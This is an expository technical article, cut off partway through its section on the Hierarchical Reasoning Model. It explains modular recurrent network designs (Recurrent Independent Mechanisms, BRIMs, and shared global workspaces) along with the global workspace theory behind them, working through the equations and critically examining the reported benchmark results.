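# Shared workspace bottlenecks between recurrent modules

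## Modules, attention and the global workspace

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. In the usual design, that memory is a single block of numbers. Other recurrent networks, such as the 2019 design Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, consist of modules. Each module is a group of recurrent units with its own state and usually its own weights. In some of these networks, the modules can exchange information only through a shared workspace, a small memory that they compete to write to and that all of them read.

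The workspace is deliberately small. Its designers expect the narrow channel to push the modules to specialize, and it also leaves less communication for an observer to monitor. But this limit may cause poor performance on tasks where many modules need each other's information at once.

### The recurrent state

At time step t the network holds a list of numbers, its hidden state hₜ₋₁, and receives an input xₜ. The simplest recurrent network computes the next state as

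hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights serve at every step. Whatever the network retains about earlier inputs has to sit somewhere in h, because it keeps no other record.

This simple version rewrites its whole state at every step and tends to lose old information. Two gated versions, long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), reduce the problem. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous state, that sets how much of a unit's old value survives. If a GRU unit holds 0.8, the new candidate value is −0.4 and the gate keeps nine tenths of the old value, the unit moves to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.68. An LSTM keeps a second internal memory beside the hidden state and has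 separate gates for erasing, writing and output. Most modular networks use LSTM or GRU units inside each module.

Gates help a network retain information, but they do not divide it into parts. If the state has 600 units, the recurrent weight matrix W has 360,000 entries, and every unit can affect every other within one step. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error on the task, and nothing in that process favors keeping one fact in one group of units. Information about the position of a ball, for example, may be spread over hundreds of units that also carry other information.

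A designer can divide a recurrent network into modules by deleting connections. A fully connected network of 600 units has 360,000 recurrent weights, but splitting it into six modules of 100 units, each connected only to itself, leaves 60,000. The modules are then six separate networks, and most tasks need some coordination between them, so the designer has to restore some communication. Most of the designs do this with attention.

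### Attention and competition

Attention is a way of fetching information by matching. Each item on offer has a key, which is a vector describing what the item contains, and a value, which is the content itself. The receiver has a query, a vector describing what would be useful to it. Learned weights produce all three. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the result is

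softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a receiver has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and attends to two items. The first has the key (1, 1, 1, 1) and the value (10, 0); the second has the key (1, 1, 0, 0) and the value (0, 10). The raw scores are 4 and 2. With d = 4, dividing by √d gives 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The receiver gets (7.3, 2.7), which is mostly the first item with a good deal of the second mixed in.

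This is soft competition, in which a better match gets a larger weight but no weight is exactly zero. Top-k selection instead keeps only the k highest scores and discards the rest before softmax. If the example has a third item with a scaled score of 0, soft competition gives the three items weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With k = 2, the third item is discarded and the first two return to 0.73 and 0.27. With k = 1, the receiver gets only the first value, with a weight of 1. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), which connected recurrent modules through a shared workspace, describes top-k as a hybrid of hard and soft selection, because it discards some items entirely but still weights the rest by score.

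The choice matters a good deal to anyone tracing a message later. Under soft competition, every module contributes at least slightly to the message. With top-k selection, an observer can list the k modules that contributed and rule out direct contributions from the rest. However, a module that is not selected during training has no effect on the message, so it receives no learning signal through the message at that step.

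Modules can use attention without a workspace. In pairwise communication, each module sends out a query and reads directly from the other modules. In several designs, modules also compete to update their state, and the winners at each step are called the active modules.

The word "attention" can mislead here, because neuroscientists use it for the brain's selection of what a person consciously perceives. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) warn that this differs in important ways from the machine-learning usage, though they still propose query-key matching to control access to an artificial workspace. A representation of the current task supplies the query, and a module gains access if its key matches. A very strong or surprising input has what they call a master key, which gives it access whatever the query.

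### Where the workspace comes from

Blackboard systems used shared workspaces long before anyone trained one. In these systems, separately written specialist programs watch a common store of partial solutions. When a program finds something it can work on, it adds a contribution that may give another program something to do. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s, worked this way. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) gives the history of the idea and of the applications that shaped it. The specialists were hand-written code, and a separate control program usually decided which one ran next.

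In *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the psychologist Bernard Baars (1988) applied the blackboard model to the mind. He proposed that the nervous system contains many specialized processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete or cooperate for access to a global workspace, and a processor that gains access can broadcast its message to all the others. No central executive assigns the work. Baars compares the arrangement to an auditorium of experts facing a problem that none of them could solve alone. In *The conscious access hypothesis*, Baars (2002) traces the theory to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's research on cognitive architectures, and adds that nobody in that tradition had made the empirical link to consciousness.

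The evidence in Baars's 1988 book is a set of contrasts between unconscious and conscious processing. Unconscious processors are fast and accurate but narrow, and they interfere little with each other. Conscious processing is slow and error-prone, and over a few seconds it handles one thing after another. Its capacity is tiny for a brain whose cortex Baars put at 55 billion neurons, since people shown a scatter of unrelated objects can take in only about four to six at a glance. But it can relate almost any content to any other, which makes it useful for problems that no existing specialized processor can handle.

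Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed a neural model of the theory and simulated it. Their workspace is a set of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many brain areas, and only one pattern of activity can occupy it at a time. The workspace neurons send top-down signals to the specialized processors. Each signal multiplies a processor unit's incoming activity by a factor between 0 and 2, so it can silence the unit or up to double its input.

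The simulated network was given the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and must name the ink colour. It needed workspace activity to name the ink when the word conflicted with it, but not to read the word aloud or to name the ink when no word interfered. The network first made a run of errors, then went through different workspace patterns for about 30 trials before settling on one that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units.

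In that simulation, Dehaene and colleagues wired the specialists in advance, with direct one-to-one connections from each word or ink colour to its spoken name. The workspace only learned to coordinate specialists that already existed. The theory still assumes that modules come before the workspace. In his lecture slides *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (2026), Dehaene presents the workspace as something that evolved to break modularity by making information held in one module available to the whole system. VanRullen and Kanai likewise suggest starting from modules that already have a function, such as networks pretrained for vision or language.

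The slides also describe a drawback of a narrow channel in people. If a second stimulus appears briefly while a first one occupies the workspace, the viewer may fail to see it, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink.

Network designers took three elements from this literature: specialists, limited write access and broadcast. The engineering does not depend on whether a system with this structure would be conscious.

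### What makes a channel narrow

An artificial workspace consists of one or more slots, each a single vector. Modules compete to write to the slots, and the workspace then broadcasts their contents to every module. Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between modules in one time step. It depends on the number of messages or connections, their size and their precision. A workspace with four slots of 32 numbers, at 32 bits per number, can hold at most 4,096 bits. A workspace with two slots that must each contain one of 512 fixed codes holds 18 bits, since it takes 9 bits to specify one of 512 codes.

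Those figures are upper limits, and a trained network may use far less. The number of slots alone is a poor guide to bandwidth, because one long, precise vector can hold more than several short ones. Top-k selection instead limits how many modules may write at each step, without making the slots smaller. A module that cannot fit its message into one step may be able to send it over several, if the task allows the delay.

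Whether a workspace is narrow also depends on what the modules contain. VanRullen and Kanai expect the shared space to be about as large as a single module's internal space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than those spaces combined. A workspace of that size could carry nearly all the information in one module but would still force a choice between modules.

### Wiring, function and tracing

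Structural modularity and specialization are easy to confuse. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. A designer can set this before training and verify it by counting connections. A module is specialized to the degree that it handles one part of the task and not the others. Measuring specialization requires testing the trained network, for example by switching off one module and recording which abilities get worse, and different measurements can disagree.

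Sparse wiring and specialisation can each occur without the other. Two sparsely connected modules may both learn the whole task, and later experiments on pairs of recurrent networks have confirmed that sparse wiring does not guarantee a division of labour. A fully connected network can also develop a cluster of units with one clear function, without a predefined boundary around it.

Traceability is how well an observer can establish which module computed what and which message changed the result. A log of the workspace records what the slots contain at every step and, under top-k selection, which modules wrote to them. To learn whether a message changed the result, the observer also has to intervene, for instance by replacing the contents of a slot and checking whether the output changes. Specialization makes the findings easier to describe, but traceability does not strictly require it,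 because an observer could follow a message exactly between two unspecialized modules.

### The hypothesis

Goyal and colleagues argue that limits on capacity encourage modules to specialize and help otherwise independent modules to synchronize. The claim about specialization goes beyond the theory that inspired it. Baars and Dehaene begin with specialists and explain how a narrow channel coordinates them, whereas Goyal and colleagues train the modules and the channel together and expect the narrowness to help produce the specialists. Evidence for the workspace theory of the brain is therefore not evidence for this claim, which only experiments on trained networks can settle.

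When modules can communicate freely, a computation can spread over many of them, with half-finished results going back and forth at every step. Limited communication plausibly favors modules that finish a job internally and send out a short result. Goyal and colleagues use the example of driving, where one specialist monitors the lane markings, another adjusts the steering, and a third uses the shared channel only to raise an alarm.

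The same scarcity could instead lead every module to develop its own copy of the same skills, because a module that can rarely obtain a result from elsewhere may learn to compute it itself. Nothing in the architecture prevents this. The outcome probably depends on the task, the size of the modules and whether each one receives the whole input.

A shared workspace appeals to people who study how a network reaches its answers mainly because it leaves them fewer messages to examine. Ten modules that each read from the other nine exchange 90 messages at every step, or 9,000 over a sequence of 100 steps. With a two-slot workspace, all communication between modules in that sequence fits into 200 vectors. The messages may also be easier to decode. Goyal and colleagues point out that modules sharing a channel need a common language, and they expect joint training to produce one. But having fewer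 messages helps only if each can be understood, and a network with limited space may pack several meanings into one vector. The workspace also doesn't make the computation inside each module easier to understand.

The drawback of a workspace's limited capacity should be clearest when many modules need information from many others within a few steps. Suppose eight modules each hold one fact that all the others need, and each slot can carry one fact. Pairwise communication can deliver all the facts in one step. A workspace with two slots needs at least four steps, so if the answer is due after two, half of the facts arrive too late.

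## Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) is a modular design whose modules communicate in pairs rather than through a shared workspace, which makes it the natural baseline for the workspace designs that followed. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that many processes in the world run separately most of the time. Two balls, for example, move independently and affect each other strongly only when they collide. If each module learns one such process, a change in one process should leave the other modules' knowledge intact.

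An ordinary recurrent network could learn the same separation, but training would have to set most of its recurrent weights to exactly zero. For k independent processes, the fraction is (k − 1)/k, or five sixths for six processes.

RIMs make modules specialize by limiting their access to the input, while the later workspace designs do so by limiting the space for messages.

### One time step

Let hₖ be the state of module k at the start of a step. The network puts the input xₜ into a matrix X together with a row of zeros, the null element, which gives a module something to attend to when the input is irrelevant to it. Each module then attends to X:

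aₖ = softmax(hₖWₖ(XWᵉ)ᵀ / √d) XWᵛ

The matrices Wᵉ and Wᵛ turn the rows of X into keys and values. Wₖ turns the module's state into its query, so the state affects how strongly the module responds to the new input.

The null element is a row of zeros, so its key is zero and its score is always 0. If the input is a single vector with score sₖ in module k, the module puts a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−sₖ)) on the input and the rest on the null element. Scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 in three modules give input weights of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. The network ranks the modules by this weight and activates a fixed number of them. If that number is two, the first two modules are activated. Each module computes its softmax separately, and the modules compete only in the ranking. The same number of modules is active at every step, even when the input is blank.

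Each active module then updates alone, with its own LSTM or GRU weights:

h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, aₖ)

An inactive module keeps its state unchanged. This saves no computation in the original implementation, which calculates an update for every module and discards those of the inactive ones. *RigLSTM* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that RIMs took 661 milliseconds per batch on images of 256 pixels, compared with 66 for an LSTM with about as many weights.

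Last, the active modules read from all the modules:

hₖ′ = h̃ₖ + softmax(qₖKᵀ / √d) V

Here hₖ′ is the module's state at the end of the step, qₖ is a query computed from h̃ₖ, and K and V contain a key and a value from every module, active or not. An inactive module may hold context that an active one needs, but only active modules read from the others.

With four of six modules active, each step has 20 links between different modules, out of a possible 30. Because attention is soft, an observer cannot rule out any of these links, so tracing a result through a 220-step sequence means examining 4,400 weighted messages. Top-k selection, which Goyal and colleagues mention as an option, would reduce that number.

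The input step also has a weakness when the input is a single vector, because aₖ is then the same vector xₜWᵛ for every module, multiplied by a different weight. Lin (2022) points this out in *Modular Neural Networks for Video Prediction*, as do Wang and colleagues, who argue that identical inputs hinder specialization. The modules' separate recurrent weights can still extract different features, though. If X has one row for each position in an image, different modules can also attend to different positions.

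### The copying task

The RIMs results come from networks with at most a few thousand units, compared against 2019 baselines. They are therefore useful for comparing designs but weak evidence of what current systems can do.

In the copying task, the network receives ten random digits, then a run of blanks, then a marker, after which it has to output the ten digits in order. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. With 50 blanks, both RIMs and LSTMs had an error of 0.00. With 200, four versions of RIMs, with five or six modules and two to four of them active, stayed at 0.00, while the LSTMs' error rose to 4.32 with 300 units and 3.56 with 600. The error is cross-entropy, which is higher when a network gives the correct digit a lower probability. If the figures are averages per digit in natural-log units, as is usual, a network that gave the nine possible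 digits equal probability would score about 2.2, so the LSTMs must have given high probability to wrong digits.

The likely explanation is that inactive modules do not change. A module that takes in the digits and then stays inactive keeps them unchanged, whether the blank period lasts 50 steps or 200. An LSTM has to preserve them through 200 updates, using gates trained on blank periods of 50 steps.

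However, the LSTM was a weak baseline. The Relational Memory Core, a recurrent network whose memory vectors all exchange information by attention at every step, scored 0.13. These vectors do not compete for the input, so most of the gap between RIMs and LSTMs probably does not depend on competition.

The appendix reports two ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. Without communication, all nine versions had errors of 0.2 to 3.3 at the training length and 0.56 to 5.0 with 200 blanks. Without input attention, and with every module active and communicating, the error was 0.0 at the training length but 0.2 to 2.9 with 200 blanks. Communication was thus necessary to learn the task properly, while competition for the input helped mainly when the blank period was longer.

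In the second ablation, removing input attention also makes every module active, so the result does not distinguish the benefit of choosing relevant modules from the benefit of leaving the others untouched. The best of these versions, with an error of 0.2, had a single module of 512 units, so a network can come close to solving this task without specialization among modules.

### How many modules should be active

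Goyal and colleagues also fed the networks MNIST images of handwritten digits, one pixel at a time. They trained the networks on 14×14-pixel images and tested them on larger versions, which lengthened the sequence from 196 steps to 256, 361 or 576. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16×16 | 19×19 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
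| RIMs, 5 of 6 modules active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, 6 of 6 modules active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |

At 19×19, four active modules beat six by 17 percentage points, but five did worse than both six and the LSTM. If a tighter limit steadily improved generalization, five should fall between four and six. With only three runs and no published spread, chance may explain the poor result with five, but then it may also explain part of the advantage of four.

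The copying task was less sensitive to the exact number of active modules. With 16 modules and 200 blanks, the error stayed at or below 0.02 with four to twelve active, but rose to 0.26 with fourteen. Goyal and colleagues put the best range at 30% to 70% of the modules.

Results from an imitation task more clearly support limiting how many modules are active. The networks learned to control a simulated running robot by imitating an expert, and Goyal and colleagues then disturbed the robot's joints in ways not seen in training. Without the disturbance, all the networks scored between 5,300 and 5,500. With it, RIMs with three of six modules active scored 3,800, compared with 2,700 for RIMs with all six active and 2,500 for an LSTM.

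Lin got the opposite result in a separate test of video prediction on Moving MNIST, a dataset in which handwritten digits drift across the frame and bounce off its edges. RIMs had a mean squared error of 96 with all six modules active and 132 with four. Lin suspects that inactive modules get too little training, since a module's weights do not change in response to steps at which it was inactive.

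The two sets of results may be compatible. Lin tested on the same kind of video as in training, whereas Goyal and colleagues report advantages mostly when conditions change. Keeping some modules inactive may reduce accuracy on familiar data but help the network handle unfamiliar data.

### Bouncing balls

The bouncing-balls task is closest to the physical idea behind the design. The input is a video of solid balls that bounce off the walls and each other, and the network learns to predict the next frame. In testing, it receives 15 true frames and then continues from its own predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained networks on four balls and tested them on six to eight, and vice versa. They also tested on videos where a "curtain" hides part of the scene. RIMs predicted the motion better than an LSTM in these tests, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units barely changed the gap.

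Goyal and colleagues released no code for this task, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. Their RIMs had five modules of 50 units each, with two modules active at a time, and the LSTM had 250 units. The table gives the error over ten predicted frames, from the best of five runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | RIMs | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 balls | 4 balls | 32.37 | 39.23 |
| 4 balls | 6–8 balls | 57.11 | 72.76 |
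| 4 balls | curtain | 34.81 | 43.99 |
| 6–8 balls | 6–8 balls | 32.64 | 28.79 |
| 6–8 balls | 4 balls | 44.29 | 54.53 |
| 6–8 balls | curtain | 33.71 | 51.73 |

RIMs did better in every test where the conditions differed from training. The LSTM did better only when both training and testing used six to eight balls. Collisions should be most frequent in this setting because it is the most crowded, and a RIM network that updates two of its five modules at a time may handle them less well. But this is only one comparison, and the LSTM could equally have done better because it fit its training data well.

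### Specialization in the trained networks

Low prediction error does not show whether each module handled its own ball, so Goyal and colleagues plotted which modules were active at each step. On the copying task, the pattern during the blanks is visibly different from the pattern while digits are arriving or leaving, so activation depends on the phase of the task. The plot does not show what an active module computed or whether an inactive one was storing the digits. Erasing one module's state during the blanks would test this.

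For the bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues gave each of six modules a separate encoder that received only one horizontal strip of the image, and allowed four modules to be active at a time. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those with a ball in their strip, but this correlation weakened as training went on. They suggest that the network needs to attend to the balls less once it can predict their motion, which is plausible. However, because the strips were assigned by hand and balls move between them, even the early pattern ties modules to places rather than to balls.

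"Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" reports an experiment that trained RIMs on videos of bouncing digits, then masked one module at a time while the network simulated 25 further frames. With two of the four or five modules active, the simulation held up fairly well under masking. With more active, the modules had co-adapted, meaning they had come to depend on one another. The evidence consists of sample images without a score, and it concerns independence more than specialization. Masking a specialized module should leave a specific gap, such as one missing digit, whereas a network of redundant copies would be unaffected.

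Lin found much more dependence between modules in an extended version of RIMs, which separates the objects in a frame before the modules receive them and then shows each module's prediction as its own image. Most of these images contained one object, so the modules looked specialized. The objects in Lin's videos never collide, so each module could in principle have predicted its object alone. But when Lin switched off communication between the modules in the trained network, none made a reasonable prediction. Disabling two of the six modules made one object disappear and turned a red square blue.

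These failures show that the trained modules depended on each other's messages, but not that communication was necessary. Switching off communication after training puts the network in a condition it wasn't trained for, and modules trained without messages might have learned to work independently.

Lin also found that several modules often predicted the same object, and that modules sometimes switched objects partway through a video. In ordinary RIMs, the activation plots for two sample videos didn't change after the first two steps, so they gave no sign that different modules took over as the scene changed. A firmer measurement requires a task with a known division of labor, and later experiments on other modular networks used such tasks.

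### Later changes to the design

Wang and colleagues tried to encourage specialization by giving the modules different inputs. Their design, RigLSTM, transforms the input into six versions and lets each module select the ones that best match its state. Its accuracy on the MNIST task at 19×19 pixels was 80.7%. Accuracy fell to 55.3% when every module received the original input, but only to 77.1% when all six modules were made active, so distinct inputs mattered far more than competition to be active. RigLSTM's activation plots are also easier to interpret, with one module active mostly on pen strokes and another mostly on the background.

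Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, kept the RIM architecture but changed the training. They updated the modules' weights quickly, over short stretches of experience, and the attention weights slowly, over stretches four times as long. Their agents learned to navigate grid worlds with less experience than agents using ordinary RIMs, and reversing the two speeds worked much worse. They attribute this to a better division of knowledge among the modules, but their evidence is the agents' reward and success rate, which do not show what each module does.

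Another objection is that assigning one module to each object would be a poor way to divide the work, even if training achieved it. In RIMs, each module has its own state and its own update rules. If four balls obey the same laws and each has its own module, all four modules have to learn those laws separately. *Object Files and Schemata* (2020) avoids this by separating states from update rules, so the same rules can apply to several objects. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (2023) likewise criticizes RIMs for conflating objects with mechanisms.

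Competition for the input is still influential. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts models, large networks that send each piece of input to a few of their many subnetworks. It replaces the full attention step with a comparison of keys and queries that takes less computation, because full attention would take too much at that scale.

Other work focused on how the modules communicate. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a layered variant with messages between layers, while the shared workspace replaced pairwise messages. Lin found modules that could not work without each other and recommended limiting how much information modules can exchange.

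## Bidirectional Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

RIMs have a single layer of modules. Bidirectional Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (BRIMs) stack two such layers and pass messages both ways between them. Sarthak Mittal and colleagues introduced the design in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bottom-up signals carry new input, while top-down signals carry context from earlier steps, which may help when the input is ambiguous. For example, people tell an E from an O more accurately inside a word such as READ than when the letter appears alone.

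Mittal and colleagues relate the top-down path to the broadcast in global workspace theory, since every module in the lower layer can read from the layer above. But BRIMs have no shared workspace. Modules in the same layer communicate in pairs, and the two layers have the same number of units, usually 300 each. Experiments on BRIMs therefore test the value of a second layer and a top-down path, but provide little evidence about the value of a narrow channel.

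### One input through two layers

A module in BRIMs chooses between three sources: a null vector of zeros, the layer below at the current step, and the layer above at the previous step. For the lowest layer, the encoded input takes the place of the layer below. The top layer has nothing above it and chooses between two sources. Number the sources 0, 1 and 2, and let q be the query that the module computes from its own previous state. The module then receives

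(w₀, w₁, w₂) = softmax(q·k₀/√d, q·k₁/√d, q·k₂/√d)

a = w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

where k and v are the key and value of each source. In each layer, the modules with the lowest null weight w₀ become active. They update their states with a and then read from the other modules in their layer, as in RIMs.

Suppose the lower layer has three modules, A, B and C, two of which can be active at once, and the null vector always scores 0. The layer above scores 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in C. A normal pixel scores 2, 2 and 1, but a noisy one matches the queries poorly and scores 0 in all three.

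| Module | Normal pixel: weights on null, input, layer above | Noisy pixel: weights on null, input, layer above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| B | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| C | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Modules A and B are active when the pixel is normal. When the pixel is noisy, C replaces B as an active module, because B had relied almost entirely on the input. A stays active but now gets most of its information from the layer above.

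The noisy pixel changes only its own score at this step, because the queries and the upper layer's key come from states that the network computed before the pixel arrived. The weight that the input loses therefore goes to the upper layer and the null vector, whose weights grow by the same factor.

The upper layer then updates within the same time step, using the lower layer's new state. It never receives the pixel directly, so noise that the lower modules filter out cannot reach it. The lower layer can receive what the upper layer computes from this pixel only at the next step.

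The second layer adds more messages to trace. For images of digits, Mittal and colleagues used six lower modules with four active, and three upper modules with two active. Each step then has 30 messages, made up of 24 within the layers, four from the upper layer to the lower, and two from the lower layer to the upper. Over the 576 pixels of a 24×24 image, that comes to 17,280 messages. In the published pseudocode, each layer has a single key and a single value, so the weights show how much a module took from the layer above but not which upper module supplied it.

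### Isolating the top-down path

Mittal and colleagues repeated the RIMs test on MNIST digits, training on 14×14-pixel images and testing on larger ones. They added the same test on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes, training at 16×16. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The Transformer is the attention-based design that most language models use.

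| Network | MNIST 16×16 | MNIST 19×19 | MNIST 24×24 | CIFAR 19×19 | CIFAR 24×24 | CIFAR 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 86.8 | 42.3 | 25.2 | 54.4 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| LSTM, two layers | 87.2 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 |
| LSTM, two layers, top-down path | 83.2 | 44.4 | 25.3 | 56.5 | 52.2 | 42.1 |
| LSTM, two layers, attention | 84.3 | 47.5 | 31.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 40.0 |
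| LSTM, two layers, attention and top-down path | 83.2 | 40.1 | 20.8 | 59.9 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 | 49.9 | 44.3 | 31.3 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 | – | – | – |
| RIMs, one layer | 88.9 | 67.1 | 38.1 | 56.9 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
| RIMs, two layers | 85.4 | 72.0 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| BRIMs | 88.6 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 52.2 |

BRIMs differ from two-layer RIMs only in having the top-down path. At the largest image sizes, the path raises accuracy from 50.3% to 51.4% on MNIST and from 46.8% to 52.2% on CIFAR. As image size increases, the gain shrinks from 3.2 to 1.1 points on MNIST and grows from 2.9 to 5.4 points on CIFAR.

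The table has no measure of spread between runs, but an earlier result gives some idea of the uncertainty. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues reported 73.4% for RIMs on 19×19 digits in 2019, against 67.1% here. The two groups may have tuned their networks differently, but the six-point gap between their results for the same design is larger than any gain from the top-down path on MNIST. The 5.4-point gain on CIFAR is more convincing, particularly because every version of the path helps at that size.

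In LSTMs with attention between the layers, the path lowers accuracy on 24×24 digits from 31.0% to 20.8% but raises it on 32×32 photographs from 40.0% to 43.0%. Mittal and colleagues argue that modules matter because they let a particular top-down signal combine with a particular bottom-up one. The MNIST figures for attention LSTMs fit this explanation, since the path lowers accuracy only when there are no modules. However, the path's largest gain in the table, from 33.2% to 42.1%, is in an LSTM with neither modules nor attention.

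Adding a second layer of modules helps more than adding the path. It takes RIMs from 38.1% to 50.3% on the largest digits and from 40.1% to 46.8% on the largest photographs. A variant whose upper layer copies the lower layer's choice of active modules did worse at those sizes, with 45.3% and 44.5%, so the upper layer seems to benefit from choosing its own.

When the images are only slightly larger than in training, BRIMs have no advantage. At 16×16, the Transformer leads BRIMs by 91.2% to 88.6%, and the Relational Memory Core and one-layer RIMs are also slightly ahead. The Transformer drops to 22.9% at 24×24, probably because it was not trained on such long sequences.

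### Language, prediction and games

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the networks predicted the next word. Their score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between, so lower is better. On the test set, BRIMs scored 36.8, two-layer RIMs 38.1, the Relational Memory Core 38.3 and an LSTM 41.8. The top-down path therefore accounts for an improvement of 1.3, but only 0.6 on the validation set. Mittal and colleagues used their own version of the Relational Memory Core, and they acknowledge that its original developers had obtained a better result than BRIMs.

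Mittal and colleagues did not include two-layer RIMs in the remaining tests, so any advantage of BRIMs could come from the second layer alone. For videos of bouncing balls, BRIMs predicted 35 further frames more accurately than an LSTM and one-layer RIMs, including when a curtain hid part of the scene. In another test, the networks learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 1,000 and then had to add as many as ten in a sequence of 2,000. BRIMs had a smaller error than the LSTM throughout, but with ten numbers their error was 11.9, worse than the 9.2 of a random baseline that was given how many numbers to add.

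The Atari results are also mixed. Mittal and colleagues trained agents three times on each of ten games, and BRIMs scored higher than RIMs on seven. The largest gains included Alien, with 4,102 points against 2,152 for RIMs, and Asterix, with 30,700 against 21,040. BRIMs scored lower on Asteroids (2,000 against 3,801), BeamRider (4,000 against 5,320) and BankHeist (1,155 against 1,195).

Mittal and colleagues suggest that top-down signals favor long-term plans and bottom-up signals favor immediate reactions. This fits the results on Asteroids and BeamRider, the two games where BRIMs clearly lost, since both are shooting games that reward quick reactions. Assault is also a shooting game, but BRIMs scored 5,700 there against 5,400, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

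### Attention weights and the position probe

The trained network seems to use the top-down path rarely, but for nearly every image. Mittal and colleagues measured attention on CIFAR images and found that, on average, only 2.86% of it went to the higher layer. Yet for 95.1% of the images, the higher layer received at least half of the attention five or more times.

They then replaced some pixels in the test images with random values. The more pixels they replaced, the more attention moved from the input to the higher layer. They take this as evidence that the network has learned to rely on prior knowledge when the input is unreliable.

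Attention weights are not enough to support that conclusion. The weights must add up to 1, so when noisy pixels match the queries poorly, the other two sources gain weight even if the higher layer contains nothing useful. A large weight also has little effect if the vector it multiplies is close to zero or if later steps discard the result. Conversely, the 2.86% could be decisive if it falls on the right pixels.

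A causal test would be to replace the top-down vector in the trained network, for example with one from another image, and count the additional errors. Comparing BRIMs with two-layer RIMs shows the effect of training without the top-down path, but it cannot show which messages mattered or whether they mattered more under noise.

The other evidence comes from a probe, a classifier that Mittal and colleagues trained to predict the positions of moving digits from the network's state. It was 88% accurate on the higher layer and 58% on the lower. They conclude that the higher layer stores the positions, which could help the lower layer model the digits' movement.

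But the same probe reached 82% on one-layer RIMs and 76% on the higher layer of an LSTM, so a network can hold readable positions without a top-down path between layers of modules. The part of BRIMs that draws the next frame receives only the lower layer's state, so that state must contain a digit's position in some form if BRIMs draw the digit in the right place. The 58% therefore means that the position is hard for the probe to read, not that the lower layer lacks it.

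The 88% also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe can read. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested this on a different two-level network. From its high-level state, a probe could detect with 88% accuracy whether the digit in a Sudoku cell repeated another in the same row. Removing the direction that the probe relied on changed the network's answers very little, and no more than removing random directions did.

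### Reuse in an exploring agent

*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) presents an agent that explores Atari games without using the score as a reward. Some of its modules represent the current screen, and others predict the representation of the next one. The agent earns a reward for prediction errors, which encourages it to seek situations it cannot yet predict.

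The paper describes the predictive model as composed of BRIMs, but the experiments used a single layer of RIMs. Two of its eight modules represented the current state, two predicted the next state and four were inactive. The experiments could not test a top-down path because there was no higher layer.

The agent outscored an earlier curiosity-driven agent on 16 of 18 games and lost on Solaris and Gravitar. On Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it scored 1,358 points against 380. Santana and colleagues credit the modular structure and write that each module becomes an expert in certain aspects of the environment. But they did not compare the agent with a version without modules or measure what each module did.

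### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

More recent evidence on whether a network needs a separate higher module comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle solver, and its successors. They are not variants of RIMs, because no modules compete to become active and the two levels do not choose between sources by attention. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, combine two Transformer modules of identical design, each with its own weights and state. With x as the input, the low-level state z_L updates several times while the high-level state z_H stays fixed, and then the high-level state updates once:

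z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

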